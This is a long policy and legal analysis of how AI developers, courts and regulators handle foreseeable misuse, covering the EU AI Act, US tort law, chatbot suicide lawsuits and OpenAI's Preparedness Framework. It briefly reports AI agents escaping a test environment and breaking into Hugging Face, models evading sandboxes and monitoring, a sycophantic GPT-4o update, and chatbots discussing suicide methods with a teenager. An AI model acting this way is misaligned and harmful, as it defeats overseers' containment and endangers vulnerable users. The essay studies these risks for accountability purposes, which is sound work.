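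Some change of mind after an accident is reasonable. Suppose a developer thinks the chance of a break-in during a year of testing is either 1% or 10%, and considers both figures equally plausible. Its overall estimate is 5.5%. If a break-in occurs within the year, the higher figure becomes ten times as likely as the lower one, and the estimate for the next year rises to

(10/11 × 10%) + (1/11 × 1%) ≈ 9.2%.

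The developer should use 9.2% for its next test, but a court judging the first test should use 5.5%, because the developer could not have known the result. Hindsight bias leads people to use the later figure, or a much higher one, as if it had been available from the start.

One remedy is to write predictions down before release. Measure 7.2 of the Code requires a developer to explain in its report to the AI Office why the risks are acceptable, and to state "the reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which that explanation would no longer hold. If the developer had written that its explanation depended on agents staying inside a sandbox, a later escape would clearly be a danger it had recognised. If it had listed the dangers carefully but missed one that outside experts also missed, the report would help its defence.

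Developers write such documents themselves, so a company could list so many conditions that none gave a useful warning, or leave out the most embarrassing one. Independent experts could check for this by assessing the evidence from before an incident without learning how it ended. They might receive several files, only some of which preceded a disaster, and rank the dangers in each. This would be difficult after a famous event such as the Hugging Face break-in, but it could work for a private conversation that no newspaper had reported.

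### When looking for danger creates evidence

A company that studies how people misuse its products learns how to protect them, but it also creates documents that someone can later use against it. *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), published by the legal group Tech Justice Law, quotes OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous" and a safety researcher's warning that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Florida's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI disregarded repeated warnings from experts inside and outside the company, according to the Florida Attorney General.

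The admission about GPT-4o came after OpenAI withdrew the update, so it doesn't prove what the company knew at release. An earlier warning from staff is more relevant if it concerned the same danger. In either case, the plaintiff's lawyers found useful material because people at OpenAI had spoken openly.

Suppose two companies have identical chatbots. One samples 100,000 conversations, finds 150 with signs of suicidal planning and records this in a memo, while the other never checks. If a user of each chatbot dies, the lawyer for the family suing the first company may obtain the memo, but the lawyer for the family suing the second has to pay an expert to show what that company would have found.

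Under an objective test, the second company should not benefit from its ignorance, since it could have taken the same sample. In practice it does benefit, because foreseeability is hard to prove. It benefits more if a penalty depends on actual knowledge, as it may where a state seeks extra money for wilful violations. The first company, however, can reduce the risk before anyone dies and show a court that it took the problem seriously.

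In California's lawsuit, the attorney general uses OpenAI's own figure of more than 80 incidents against the company, and also accuses it of refusing to provide details about them. A lawyer could reasonably conclude either that OpenAI should have disclosed more or that it should have done less to count the incidents.

The Code offers a modest remedy in Recital 10, where its signatories recognise that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing". The recital also gives a reason to keep records before incidents happen, since relevant information may be lost or overwritten by the time a company learns of them. However, the recital can't stop a Californian court from considering a report as evidence, and a document that admits no fault can still help to prove what a company knew.

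Under Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a plaintiff generally can't use a safety measure taken after an accident to prove negligence or a defect. The purpose is to avoid discouraging repairs. In a federal case, the rule could cover OpenAI's decision to withdraw the GPT-4o update. It probably wouldn't cover test results from before the release, and courts have disagreed about whether it covers an investigation afterwards.

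Under the US Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, hospitals can report errors to specialist organisations, and courts generally can't use these reports in lawsuits. The patient's original medical records can still be used as evidence. A similar law for AI could protect a developer's analysis of a near miss but not the conversation, complaint or log it describes. Meserole asks for clearer rules on when the public can see sensitive information that companies voluntarily give to the government.

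Such protection would disadvantage people like the accountant, because the memo a company most wants to keep out of court may be the clearest proof that it knew about a danger and did nothing. Protecting only reports shared promptly with a regulator or other developers would limit this harm, because the information would at least reach someone who could act on it.

Another approach is to require every large developer to sample conversations, consult vulnerable groups and keep records of complaints. No company could then gain an advantage over its competitors by staying ignorant, and a missing record would count against the company that should have kept it. Regulators would need to check the quality of the work, since a company could still meet the requirement with a tiny sample or a survey with no useful questions.

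Independent evaluators make it harder for a developer to avoid learning about problems with its model. Under Measure 3.5, a developer can't retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally can't delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days. If a developer chose not to test its chatbot on conversations about medication, the developer and the accountant's lawyer could both still learn how the chatbot performs from an independent evaluator's paper.

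## Who has to foresee misuse, and who has to prove it

American courts generally require the injured person to prove the case, so the accountant who sues over his illness has to find the evidence himself. Before release, the company was responsible for looking for the danger, if anyone was. The duty to look for misuse in advance determines who does the research and pays for it. It is separate from the burden of proof, which determines who loses if the evidence is still unclear after someone has been hurt.

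The burden of proof can decide a case when the evidence is evenly balanced. Suppose a hundred families each sue a company over a death, and in each case there is a 50% chance that a reasonable safeguard would have prevented it. If the families must show that a safeguard would probably have prevented the death, they all lose, although about fifty of the deaths were preventable. They all win if the company must instead show that a safeguard would probably have failed, although about fifty of the deaths would have happened even with one.

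### A chain of three companies

Under the AI Act, a company's duty to look for misuse depends on its place in the supply chain. Suppose a developer sells access to a general-purpose model. A software company uses the model to build an assistant that answers employees' questions about pay and holidays, and consistently limits it to that purpose. A supermarket chain buys the assistant, and its managers start uploading attendance records and asking it whom to promote. Annex III of the Act lists promotion decisions as a high-risk use.

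The model developer must give the software company documents that explain what the model can and can't do. If the model poses systemic risk and the developer follows the Code of Practice, it must also consider other companies' products. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires the developer to test the model with tools like those in planned products. The same applies to products built on similar models, if the developer knows of them and "cannot exclude" a similar use of its own model. The testing requirements cover only systemic risks, so they don't apply to unfair promotions at a supermarket.

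The software company is the provider of the assistant. Because it sells the assistant for a purpose that is not high-risk, Article 9 does not require it to evaluate foreseeable misuse.

The supermarket has changed the assistant's purpose, so under Article 25(1)(c) it becomes the provider of a high-risk system. Once the high-risk rules apply, it will have to evaluate foreseeable misuse itself. Article 25(2) normally requires the original provider to help by supplying information and technical access. But the original provider does not have to hand over its documentation if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system, as the software company did. The supermarket would then bear the full duty to foresee misuse without most of the information it needs.

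This exception is fair to the software company, which shouldn't have to assist with a use it prohibited. But it works badly for the supermarket's employees, who would be safer if someone with technical knowledge examined the system.

If the software company had sold the assistant for promotion decisions from the start, it would have been the provider and would have had to anticipate and evaluate misuse under Article 9. Article 25(4) would have required a written agreement with the model developer on the information and access the company needed. The supermarket, as a deployer, would mostly have had to notice problems. It would have had to follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and report risks.

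The managers have no separate duties under these rules, because the supermarket is responsible for its use of the system. Someone who uses a chatbot for personal reasons isn't a deployer either, so the Act doesn't require them to foresee anything.

### What developers do when they can't tell

Developers who have a duty to look for misuse also need a rule for inconclusive results. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI reports that it has treated models as crossing a capability threshold when it could not rule out that they did, even without direct evidence. Models treated this way get stronger safeguards. But OpenAI gives this as an example of its past caution and does not promise to do the same with every model. The final decision is a "holistic judgment" based on all the evidence.

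Anthropic recommends that developers make a "strong argument" for safety. For known chemical and biological weapons, they should argue that using the model or stealing its weights will not make individuals or fairly small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Finding no evidence of danger would not be enough to meet this standard.

The recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following [it] unilaterally". It argues that if one company paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace. Anthropic expects to meet the standard for known weapons but does not guarantee it. It does not define "strong", and it acknowledges that developers may disagree about what good risk assessment requires. It would prefer third parties to decide which developers must make such arguments and whether the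 arguments are adequate.

The Code of Practice has an exemption that works the other way. Under Appendix 2.2, a developer can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than an older reference model, for a particular systemic risk, if it meets three conditions:

1. After identifying the systemic risks, the developer does not "reasonably foresee" any materially different risk scenario for the new model.
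2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model on quick tests of general and dangerous capabilities, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk.
3. The developer knows of no difference that could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and has no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk has risen.

A developer that meets these conditions does not need independent external evaluators to test the new model for that risk. Failing to foresee a new scenario therefore helps the developer, whereas OpenAI's practice is to count uncertainty against the model.

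The exemption is sensible because developers release many small updates, and the European Commission suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Repeating all of them after a trivial change would waste time that evaluators could spend on a more dangerous model. The developer also has to look for risks before claiming the exemption, and the word "reasonably" means it can't rely on a careless search.

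But the first condition, which depends on the developer's own foresight, requires no safety margin for uncertainty, unlike the second and third. The exemption also removes the outside evaluators who might have noticed a missing scenario. Suppose an update makes a model more willing to help with cyberattacks without making it more skilled. Capability tests would show no change, and if the developer hadn't noticed the new willingness, it might claim the exemption in good faith. A modest remedy would be to have an outsider read the list of scenarios, which would take far less time than testing the model.

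Other parts of the Code are stricter. Its first recital calls for developers to use state-of-the-art methods unless a simpler method can "conclusively" rule out systemic risk. If a developer needs external evaluators but can't find qualified ones, it must treat their absence as an additional source of uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

### Negligence and defective design in American courts

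In a negligence case, the injured person must prove that the company owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the harm. Mukherjee and Chang explain that American law imposes a duty of reasonable care on anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm. Separately, commercial sellers are liable for defective products, which the *Restatement* defines mainly as tangible property. Someone who sues over a defective chatbot may therefore first have to persuade the court that it is a product.

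To decide whether a company was careless, judges sometimes use a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose while nobody was aboard. Judge Learned Hand proposed that a defendant is negligent if

B < P × L,

where B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the loss.

Suppose a safeguard for conversations about suicide costs $4 million a year and would prevent two deaths a year, and a court values each death at $10 million. The safeguard would prevent an expected loss of $20 million a year, so a company that omits it is negligent. If it would prevent only one death every five years, the expected loss prevented falls to $2 million a year, and the company isn't negligent. The ALARP principle might still require the safeguard, because the cost is only twice the benefit and so perhaps not grossly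 disproportionate.

Foreseeability affects P, which should be the probability a reasonable company would have estimated beforehand. Courts rarely have such exact figures, and juries decide what a reasonable company would have done.

A claim of defective design concerns the product more than the company's conduct. In many states, the injured person must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. For a chatbot, the alternative might be a version that stops discussing suicide methods and refers the user to help.

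California makes this easier for plaintiffs. Since *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co.* (1978), a plaintiff can argue that a product was less safe than ordinary consumers would expect in a foreseeable use, or show that the design caused the injury. In the second case, the company must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks, and it loses if the evidence is evenly balanced.

A company generally has no duty to control strangers, and a stranger's crime can break the chain of causation between the company's carelessness and the harm. The main exception is when the risk of that crime is part of what made the company's conduct careless. For example, a hotel that leaves its room keys on an unattended desk can't escape liability for a theft by blaming the thief.

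OpenAI relies on the general rule in a case about the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. A woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company wants a federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone.

That is a good argument against a duty to warn if nothing in the conversations revealed a plan, since a company can't warn people about an attack it doesn't know about. It is a weaker answer to a claim of defective design, because a developer can expect that some users will be planning violence, and can design its model to discourage them, without knowing who they are.

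### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly includes software, so a person hurt by a chatbot will not have to argue that the chatbot is a product. People can claim compensation for medically recognised damage to psychological health, which would include the accountant's illness if a doctor diagnosed it.

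A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's "reasonably foreseeable use", which a recital extends to misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration or the foreseeable behaviour of children.

The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but the directive makes this easier in several ways:

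- **Disclosure.** If the claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company fails to do so, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- **Broken safety rules.** The court also presumes a defect if the product breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm.
- **Obvious malfunction.** The same presumption applies if the product obviously malfunctioned during reasonably foreseeable use.
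- **Technical complexity.** If proof is excessively difficult, for instance because the technology is complex, the person may only need to show that a defect or causal link is likely.

The company can rebut each presumption. In most member states, it can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. The test is objective, so a company can't rely on its own ignorance.

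The presumption about safety rules connects the duty to foresee misuse with the burden of proving it. Suppose a company sells a high-risk recruitment system in 2028 without evaluating foreseeable misuse, and such misuse causes someone a psychological injury. The company would have broken Article 9 of the AI Act, so a court might presume that the system was defective, and the company would have to prove otherwise. Article 9 doesn't apply to a chatbot that isn't high-risk, so the accountant would have to rely on disclosure or technical complexity.

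Companies can't exclude this liability through their terms of service. They also can't reduce what they owe an injured person by showing that a third party, such as a hacker, contributed to the harm, but the injured person's own fault can reduce or eliminate the compensation.

### Colorado's narrower rule

Colorado has moved away from foreseeability. Its 2024 AI act would have required developers to take reasonable care against known or reasonably foreseeable risks of discrimination from the intended uses of high-risk systems. The state never implemented the act (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*), and in May 2026 it replaced it with a law on automated tools that influence important decisions, such as those about jobs, housing and loans.

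The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) requires developers to tell deployers about a tool's intended uses and its "known harmful or inappropriate uses". The 2024 act required disclosure of "reasonably foreseeable uses" instead of intended ones. Under the new law, a developer therefore has to disclose a harmful use it knows about, but not one it merely should have predicted.

The new law also has courts divide liability between developers and deployers according to their relative fault in lawsuits under the state's existing discrimination laws. But a developer is liable only if the deployer used the tool in a way that the developer intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or contracted for. If an employer uses a tool as advertised to score job applicants and the scores are biased, the developer may share the liability. If a landlord uses the same tool to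 choose tenants, a rejected tenant can hold only the landlord liable under this rule, even if that use was foreseeable.

Colorado also gives more weight to a chatbot's terms of service than the European Commission would under its draft guidelines. Colorado's law exempts a chatbot if nobody markets, configures or intends it for important decisions and an acceptable use policy prohibits such uses. The company with the CV video would not qualify because it advertised the use. If it deleted the video, it would have a much better chance of an exemption in Colorado than in the EU.

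Another exception could give a model developer a reason not to ask what its customers are building. A company that makes a component is not a developer under the law if somebody builds the component into a decision-making tool without the company's "actual knowledge".

These limits on liability concern discrimination. The law preserves product liability claims, so it would not protect the maker of a chatbot that encouraged a Colorado resident's suicide.

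The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). The attorney general must adopt detailed rules by that date. Business groups have asked him to revisit his proposals, partly because companies would have so little time to comply (Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*).

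### Garcia, Raine and the terms of service

Developers sometimes argue that they are not responsible because the user broke the terms of service. Two lawsuits over the deaths of teenagers show how far this defence has succeeded.

Megan Garcia, the mother of Sewell Setzer III, sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, in a Florida federal court in October 2024. She also sued its founders and Google. Her claims included negligence and defective design. Character Technologies asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing mainly that the chatbot's words were protected speech and that the app was not a product.

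In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to continue. She declined to treat the chatbot's output as speech at that stage. She held that the app was a product for claims about its design rather than the ideas it expressed. She also accepted that the company could owe a duty of care, because Garcia had alleged that releasing the app created a foreseeable risk. A judge assumes at this stage that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the decision did not establish that the app had caused the death.

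The judge did not rule on whether breaking the terms of service would have been a defence. Character.AI would have had difficulty arguing that Sewell was too young to use the product, because he was 14 and it then accepted American users from the age of 13. The parties announced in January 2026 that they had agreed to settle, so no jury considered the case. Stan (2026) reports in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* that courts have rejected chatbot companies' attempts to use Section 230, the American law that protects websites from liability for what other people post.

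The defence is much more prominent in *Raine v. OpenAI*. Matthew and Maria Raine sued in San Francisco in August 2025 over the death of their sixteen-year-old son, Adam, that April. They allege that ChatGPT discussed suicide methods with him, and that nobody intervened even though OpenAI's systems flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm.

In its answer that November, OpenAI attributed the death at least partly to Adam's misuse of ChatGPT. Its terms did not allow minors to use ChatGPT without a parent's consent, and they prohibited using it for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

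A breach of the terms is unlikely to defeat the claim by itself. Under California's standard jury instructions, a company that relies on misuse must prove that the misuse was so extraordinary that the company could not reasonably have foreseen it, and should therefore count as the sole cause of the harm. A rule against using a chatbot for self-harm suggests that the company foresaw that use. The referrals to help are evidence that OpenAI took some care, but also that it expected such conversations.

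OpenAI has better arguments about causation and shared fault. It could argue that Adam would have died even if he had never used ChatGPT, or that his own conduct contributed to his death. If a jury set the damages at $10 million and attributed 30% of the fault to him, OpenAI would owe no more than $7 million. But jurors may be reluctant to blame a distressed sixteen-year-old, and they could conclude that a chatbot offered to the public should withstand a teenager's attempts to get around its safeguards.

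The defence fits some newer cases even less well. Charbel Habib is suing OpenAI over the death of his fifteen-year-old son, Mathias. He told a reporter that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" appeared 32 times in three of his son's ChatGPT sessions, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026). It is hard to see which rule the harmful conversations broke if they were largely about the philosophy of a good life.

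OpenAI's age rules are in dispute too. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued the company on 14 October 2026, accusing it of creating a false impression of safety, partly by claiming age ratings of 12+ and 13+ for its app. A company that presents its app as suitable for young teenagers can't easily argue that their use of it was unforeseeable.

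Many of the Californian lawsuits against OpenAI are now part of a single coordinated proceeding, which includes 33 cases according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The terms-of-service defence seems to be unresolved, since the families were still fighting in court over OpenAI's responsibility when KQED reported on them on 1 December.

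The value of a ban on a use varies considerably between these legal systems:

| Claim | What the injured person must prove | What the developer may have to prove | Value of a ban on the use |
|---|---|---|---|
| US negligence | Duty, carelessness, causation and harm | The injured person's own fault | Limited, and it may show that the developer foresaw the use |
| Design defect in California, risk-benefit test | The design caused the harm | The benefits outweigh the risks, or the misuse was extraordinary | Limited, for the same reason |
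| EU Product Liability Directive | Defect, harm and causation, with help from presumptions | Evidence against any presumption, or that nobody could have discovered the defect | Can't exclude liability |
| Discrimination in Colorado | A breach of discrimination law through a use the developer intended or promoted | Its share of the fault was smaller | High, if the developer's marketing and contracts match it |

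### Should developers carry the burden?

One reason to place both burdens on developers is that they can often prevent harm with the least effort. A single change to a model protects all of its users, whereas warnings work only if millions of people read and follow them. Software companies reply that customers know far more about how they use a product. In the earlier example, the model developer did not know that supermarket managers were uploading attendance records. This is a good reason to divide the duty according to what each company can know, but that division requires companies to share information, which makes the exception in Article 25(2) hard to defend.

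Developers also hold most of the evidence. A critic of shifting the burden of proof could answer that courts should order developers to disclose it and still require the injured person to prove the case. Disclosure works well when the records exist but achieves little if the company never investigated the danger. A presumption against such a company gives it a reason to investigate.

Neither a "strong argument" nor reasonable care requires a developer to prove that nobody will ever misuse its model. No developer could prove that, and trying to could delay a medical tool that would save lives. The most obvious objection to both standards is the work and delay they could still impose. Anthropic suggests that one analysis could cover a broad category of models, so a developer need not start again with every release. Courts can also count the lost benefits of a delayed or restricted product as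 part of the burden of a precaution.

Small firms would find these costs harder to bear. A $3 million assessment is 0.03% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion, and 60% for one that takes in $5 million. The Code therefore allows simplified compliance for smaller companies, and the AI Office may help them with external evaluations. Anthropic also wants regulators to spare smaller developers unnecessary work. But a dangerous model is just as harmful when a small company releases it. It would be safer to base exemptions mainly on what the model can do, and to give small companies public help with the assessment.

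Once developers of open-weight models have published the weights, they can't monitor most users, withdraw the model or stop people from removing its safeguards. If they were liable for every later misuse, many would probably stop publishing, and researchers and small businesses would lose useful models. The EU's directive partly addresses this concern by excluding free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

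A developer that publishes a model's weights knows beforehand that it won't be able to recall them. That is a reason to take more care before publication, especially with models that could help with mass-casualty weapons. It would be unreasonable to demand monitoring that the developer can't perform, but companies that later host the model or build products on it can monitor their own users.

Finally, some people argue that users should answer for their own choices. An adult who deliberately tricks a chatbot into helping with fraud deserves more blame than the company that made it, and a company that fears liability for what such people do may restrict everyone else's use. But holding the developer responsible for its own carelessness doesn't excuse the fraudster, whom the state can still prosecute. Courts can also reduce compensation when an adult's recklessness contributed to their injury.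 They have much less reason to do so for a child, or for someone like the accountant, who broke no rule and did not realise he was becoming ill.

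## How the definitions decide which harms are tested

A developer tests a model for a harm only if someone at the company has thought of the harm, judged it serious enough, found a way to measure it and decided that the release needs the test. For harms it doesn't test, the developer relies on its usage policy and on monitoring, which mostly take effect once people have the model.

### OpenAI's five criteria

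According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company closely tracks a capability only if the resulting risk is "plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable". OpenAI drew partly on an earlier framework from Meta.

Suppose a fraudster uses a chatbot to write to 5,000 pensioners, pretending to be a grandchild in trouble. If 2% of them send $3,000 each, the fraudster makes $300,000.

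OpenAI considers a risk *plausible* if it can identify a causal pathway from frontier AI to severe harm. This criterion is harder to apply to dangers that nobody has described than to familiar ones, such as a chatbot helping with fraud. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects that the framework covers only "specific named and measurable things that might go wrong". This describes the framework's limits fairly, though testers cannot write a test for a danger that nobody has identified.

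A risk is *measurable* if OpenAI can build or adopt capability tests that closely track the potential for harm. Testers can check whether a model writes convincing begging letters, but they would find it much harder to measure how a lonely teenager will feel after six months of nightly conversations with it, because the result depends on the teenager as well as the model.

This criterion can exclude even the most serious harms. In April 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking risks from nuclear and radiological weapons, partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development without access to classified information. It still trains its models to refuse dangerous requests about these weapons, and tests whether they do.

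A harm counts as *severe* only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Ordinary fraud falls far short of this threshold, since it would take about 670,000 fraudsters like the one above to steal $200 billion.

The result for suicide is less obvious. OpenAI's estimate implied that 1.2 million weekly users had signs of suicidal planning. If a chatbot's bad replies caused one extra death a year for every 500 people in a group that size (an invented rate), there would be 2,400 extra deaths a year. Unlike California's law, OpenAI's definition isn't limited to single incidents, but nothing in the framework suggests that the company adds up separate deaths this way.

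An outcome is *net new* if people could not achieve it with the tools of 2021, "including at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost". Because scale and cost count, whether a harm is net new depends on how it is described, as foreseeability does in negligence law. Criminals were impersonating grandchildren long before 2021, so this fraud is not net new if OpenAI describes it as lying to pensioners for money, but it is if OpenAI describes it as one person holding 5,000 personal conversations for a few dollars.

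Finally, the harm must be *instantaneous or irremediable*, meaning that people feel it immediately or that no feasible measure can remedy it. This is a reasonable way to set priorities, since a company can correct a slow and reversible harm after release, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update within days. But a harm can build slowly and still end irreversibly. A suicide after months of conversations could be classed as sudden or gradual, depending on whether one looks at the death or the conversations.

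If a risk does not meet every criterion, OpenAI can put the capability in a Research Category, for which it develops scenarios and tests but has not yet set thresholds. One Research Category is "long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI also warned in the framework that models with this ability might get around sandboxes and monitoring. Fifteen months later, its agents left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had described this danger well before it was ready to measure it, although the framework does require safeguards against misaligned models once they are capable enough in a tracked area.

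A release also has to be within the framework's scope. The framework covers new frontier models, but incremental updates only if they could plausibly reach a threshold that existing safeguards don't address, for example through an unexpectedly large gain in capability. The GPT-4o update changed the model's manner more than its abilities, so it probably wouldn't have qualified.

### How persuasion left the framework

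OpenAI used to track persuasion alongside weapons and cyberattacks. On 15 April 2025 it removed persuasion from the framework because the risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", but it did not say which criteria they failed. One likely criterion is severity, since few persuasion campaigns kill thousands of people. Another is speed, because public opinion usually shifts gradually and opponents can respond.

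OpenAI also argued that many of the problems need solutions across society. It pointed to its work on standards for labelling the origin of AI-generated content and its support for state legislation on the subject. The company itself would address persuasion through the Model Spec, limits on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

These measures can work, but they differ from the commitment OpenAI makes for tracked capabilities. If a model reaches the High threshold for one of those capabilities, OpenAI promises not to release it until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. Since April 2025, no level of persuasive ability has triggered that promise under the framework.

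OpenAI released the flattering update later the same month, but its connection to the removal of persuasion is weak. Persuasion tests usually measure whether a model can change someone's mind, and the updated model mostly agreed with what people already thought, so a company could have run every available persuasion test and still missed the problem.

### Whether the 2026 revisions keep the criteria

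Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that in August 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI announced it was rewriting the framework, most of which dates from 2023. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI says it needs an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". It describes changes to how it contains, monitors and aligns its models during development, but proposes no new criteria for choosing risks.

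Two weeks later, OpenAI applied the existing cybersecurity threshold to Astra and linked to the April 2025 version of the framework. *Managing frontier AI risk*, a November statement from OpenAI, is organised by stage: containing models during research, testing and monitoring them during internal use, and protecting against misuse after release. OpenAI therefore still seems to choose its tracked risks by the 2025 criteria, and none of these changes would obviously make persuasion a tracked risk again.

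The August statement shows how a company's view of where danger lies can affect what it monitors. OpenAI had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest, which was internal deployments and the training of its most advanced models, and had not monitored every run in which a model could use tools. The attack on Hugging Face began in an evaluation. OpenAI now monitors all evaluations with tools for models at or above the level of Sol, one of its current models.

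### Testing for manipulation or watching for it

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework no longer covers persuasion. Its Frontier Governance Framework does cover one part of it, harmful manipulation, because the European Code of Practice requires every signatory to assess that risk.

Google treats manipulation as a capability it can test. Its Frontier Safety Framework sets a threshold for models that can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, enough to add expected harm at severe scale. OpenAI's approach is still exploratory. It estimates the probability and severity of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but not yet from manipulation, which it prefers to monitor after release.

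Suppose a political consultant plans to run two hundred fake personas before an election. Under Google's approach, staff would measure how far the model can shift people's views before releasing it. Under OpenAI's, investigators would look for the consultant's accounts once they were active. The investigators might see all two hundred posting similar material on a schedule, a pattern that no test of a single conversation could reveal.

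But monitoring would not necessarily show that a new model had become more persuasive. If 3% of readers changed their minds after talking to the old model and 6% did after talking to the new one, investigators might see the same number of suspicious accounts even though the campaign had changed twice as many minds. A company therefore needs to test how dangerous the model is as well as monitor who is exploiting it.

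Monitoring also detects misuse late. OpenAI's monitoring found Russian and Iranian influence campaigns, and in October 2026 the company announced that it had banned the accounts behind them. The Record reported that month that some of the Russian operators' false claims had already spread far enough to draw official denials, while the Iranian operators' social media comments seemed to attract little attention.

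### What developers write on model cards

OpenAI and Google explain how they treat manipulation, but most developers have no safety framework, so their model cards are often the only public evidence of which harms they considered. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) collected 461,181 cards from Hugging Face in July 2024 and searched them for sections on risks, limitations, bias, misuse and similar topics.

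Such sections appeared on 64,116 cards, or 14%. About 85% of them described no risks. In 52,983 cases the developer had left the template's request for information in place, and most of the other empty sections referred readers to another card. Developers described risks on the remaining 9,668 cards, about 2% of the total.

Those cards contained 37,401 mentions of risks, including repeats. The researchers used GPT-4o to extract the risks and sort them into seven categories. They then compared the results with 967 risks from academic and industry frameworks and with 869 real incidents in the AI Incident Database, which volunteers compile from press reports.

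Malicious use accounted for more than 22% of the incidents but only about 4% of the risks that developers named, compared with 17% of those that researchers named. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone made up 15% of the incidents. In one incident, criminals used deepfake videos to cheat immigrants in Canada out of thousands of dollars.

Bias and toxic content made up 44% of the risks developers described, compared with 27% of incidents. Technical failures, such as problems with texts longer than 128 tokens, made up 37% of developers' risks and 24% of incidents. This technical focus is largely to be expected, since the examples of out-of-scope uses in the original proposal for model cards were also technical. Over-reliance and loss of human agency made up just 0.6% of the risks developers described, compared with 2% of incidents and 7% of the risks researchers described.

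When developers did hint at misuse, they often gave too little detail for a tester to use. The model card for one video-generation model includes a warning that the model "outputs realistic faces", but not who might use the faces or for what, so a tester couldn't write a scenario from it.

Rao and colleagues suggest that experts overlook malicious use because it depends on unpredictable human behaviour. That explains why a developer might not predict a particular scheme, but it is a less convincing reason for overlooking fraud as a category, since the incident database contains dozens of examples.

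The study has several limits. The cards are more than two years old, and malicious use had already quadrupled as a share of the risks developers listed since a similar collection in October 2022. Individuals as well as large companies publish on Hugging Face, and a hobbyist's plant classifier may be of no use to a fraudster, in which case it is reasonable for its card to omit fraud. Copying also distorts the figures, because 96% of the risk sections were exact duplicates and the main comparison counts every copy.

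GPT-4o also made mistakes, agreeing with human judgement on 84% of a sample of 50 risks. These errors probably don't explain the gap between 4% and 22%, because almost all of them would have to run in one direction. Press coverage is a bigger problem, because journalists are more likely to report a deepfake of a politician than a wrong dose on a hospital ward. The 22% is therefore malicious use's share of reported incidents, not of all harm. The cards also don't show what developers tested, since a developer can test for fraud without mentioning it, or mention fraud without testing for it.

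### Four cases

Four people show how the different definitions work in practice:

- A **novice** with a biology degree asks a chatbot for help making a known biological weapon.
- The **fraudster** writes to the 5,000 pensioners.
- A lonely **14-year-old** talks to a general chatbot every night and calls it a best friend.
- A **nurse** asks a general assistant for drug doses and, after months of correct answers, no longer checks them.

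In the table, "tested" means the developer's framework or the Code provides for assessing the case before release. "In scope" means a framework or law covers the case without clearly requiring a test. "Left" means the developer can, under that framework or law, leave the case to its usage policy and monitoring.

| | Novice | Fraudster | 14-year-old | Nurse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Tested | Left | Left | Left |
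| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Tested | Left | Left | Left |
| Google's Frontier Safety Framework | Tested | Left | Left | Left |
| Meta's Advanced AI Scaling Framework | Tested | In scope only for large-scale scams | Left | Left |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | In scope if the weapon could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people | Left | Left | Left |
| EU Code of Practice | Tested | Arguable | In scope at first, but easy to drop | Probably left |
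| EU AI Act, rules for high-risk systems | Left | Left | Left | In scope if the tool is high-risk |
| California's SB 243 | Left | Left | In scope if the chatbot is a companion and the operator knows the user's age | Left |

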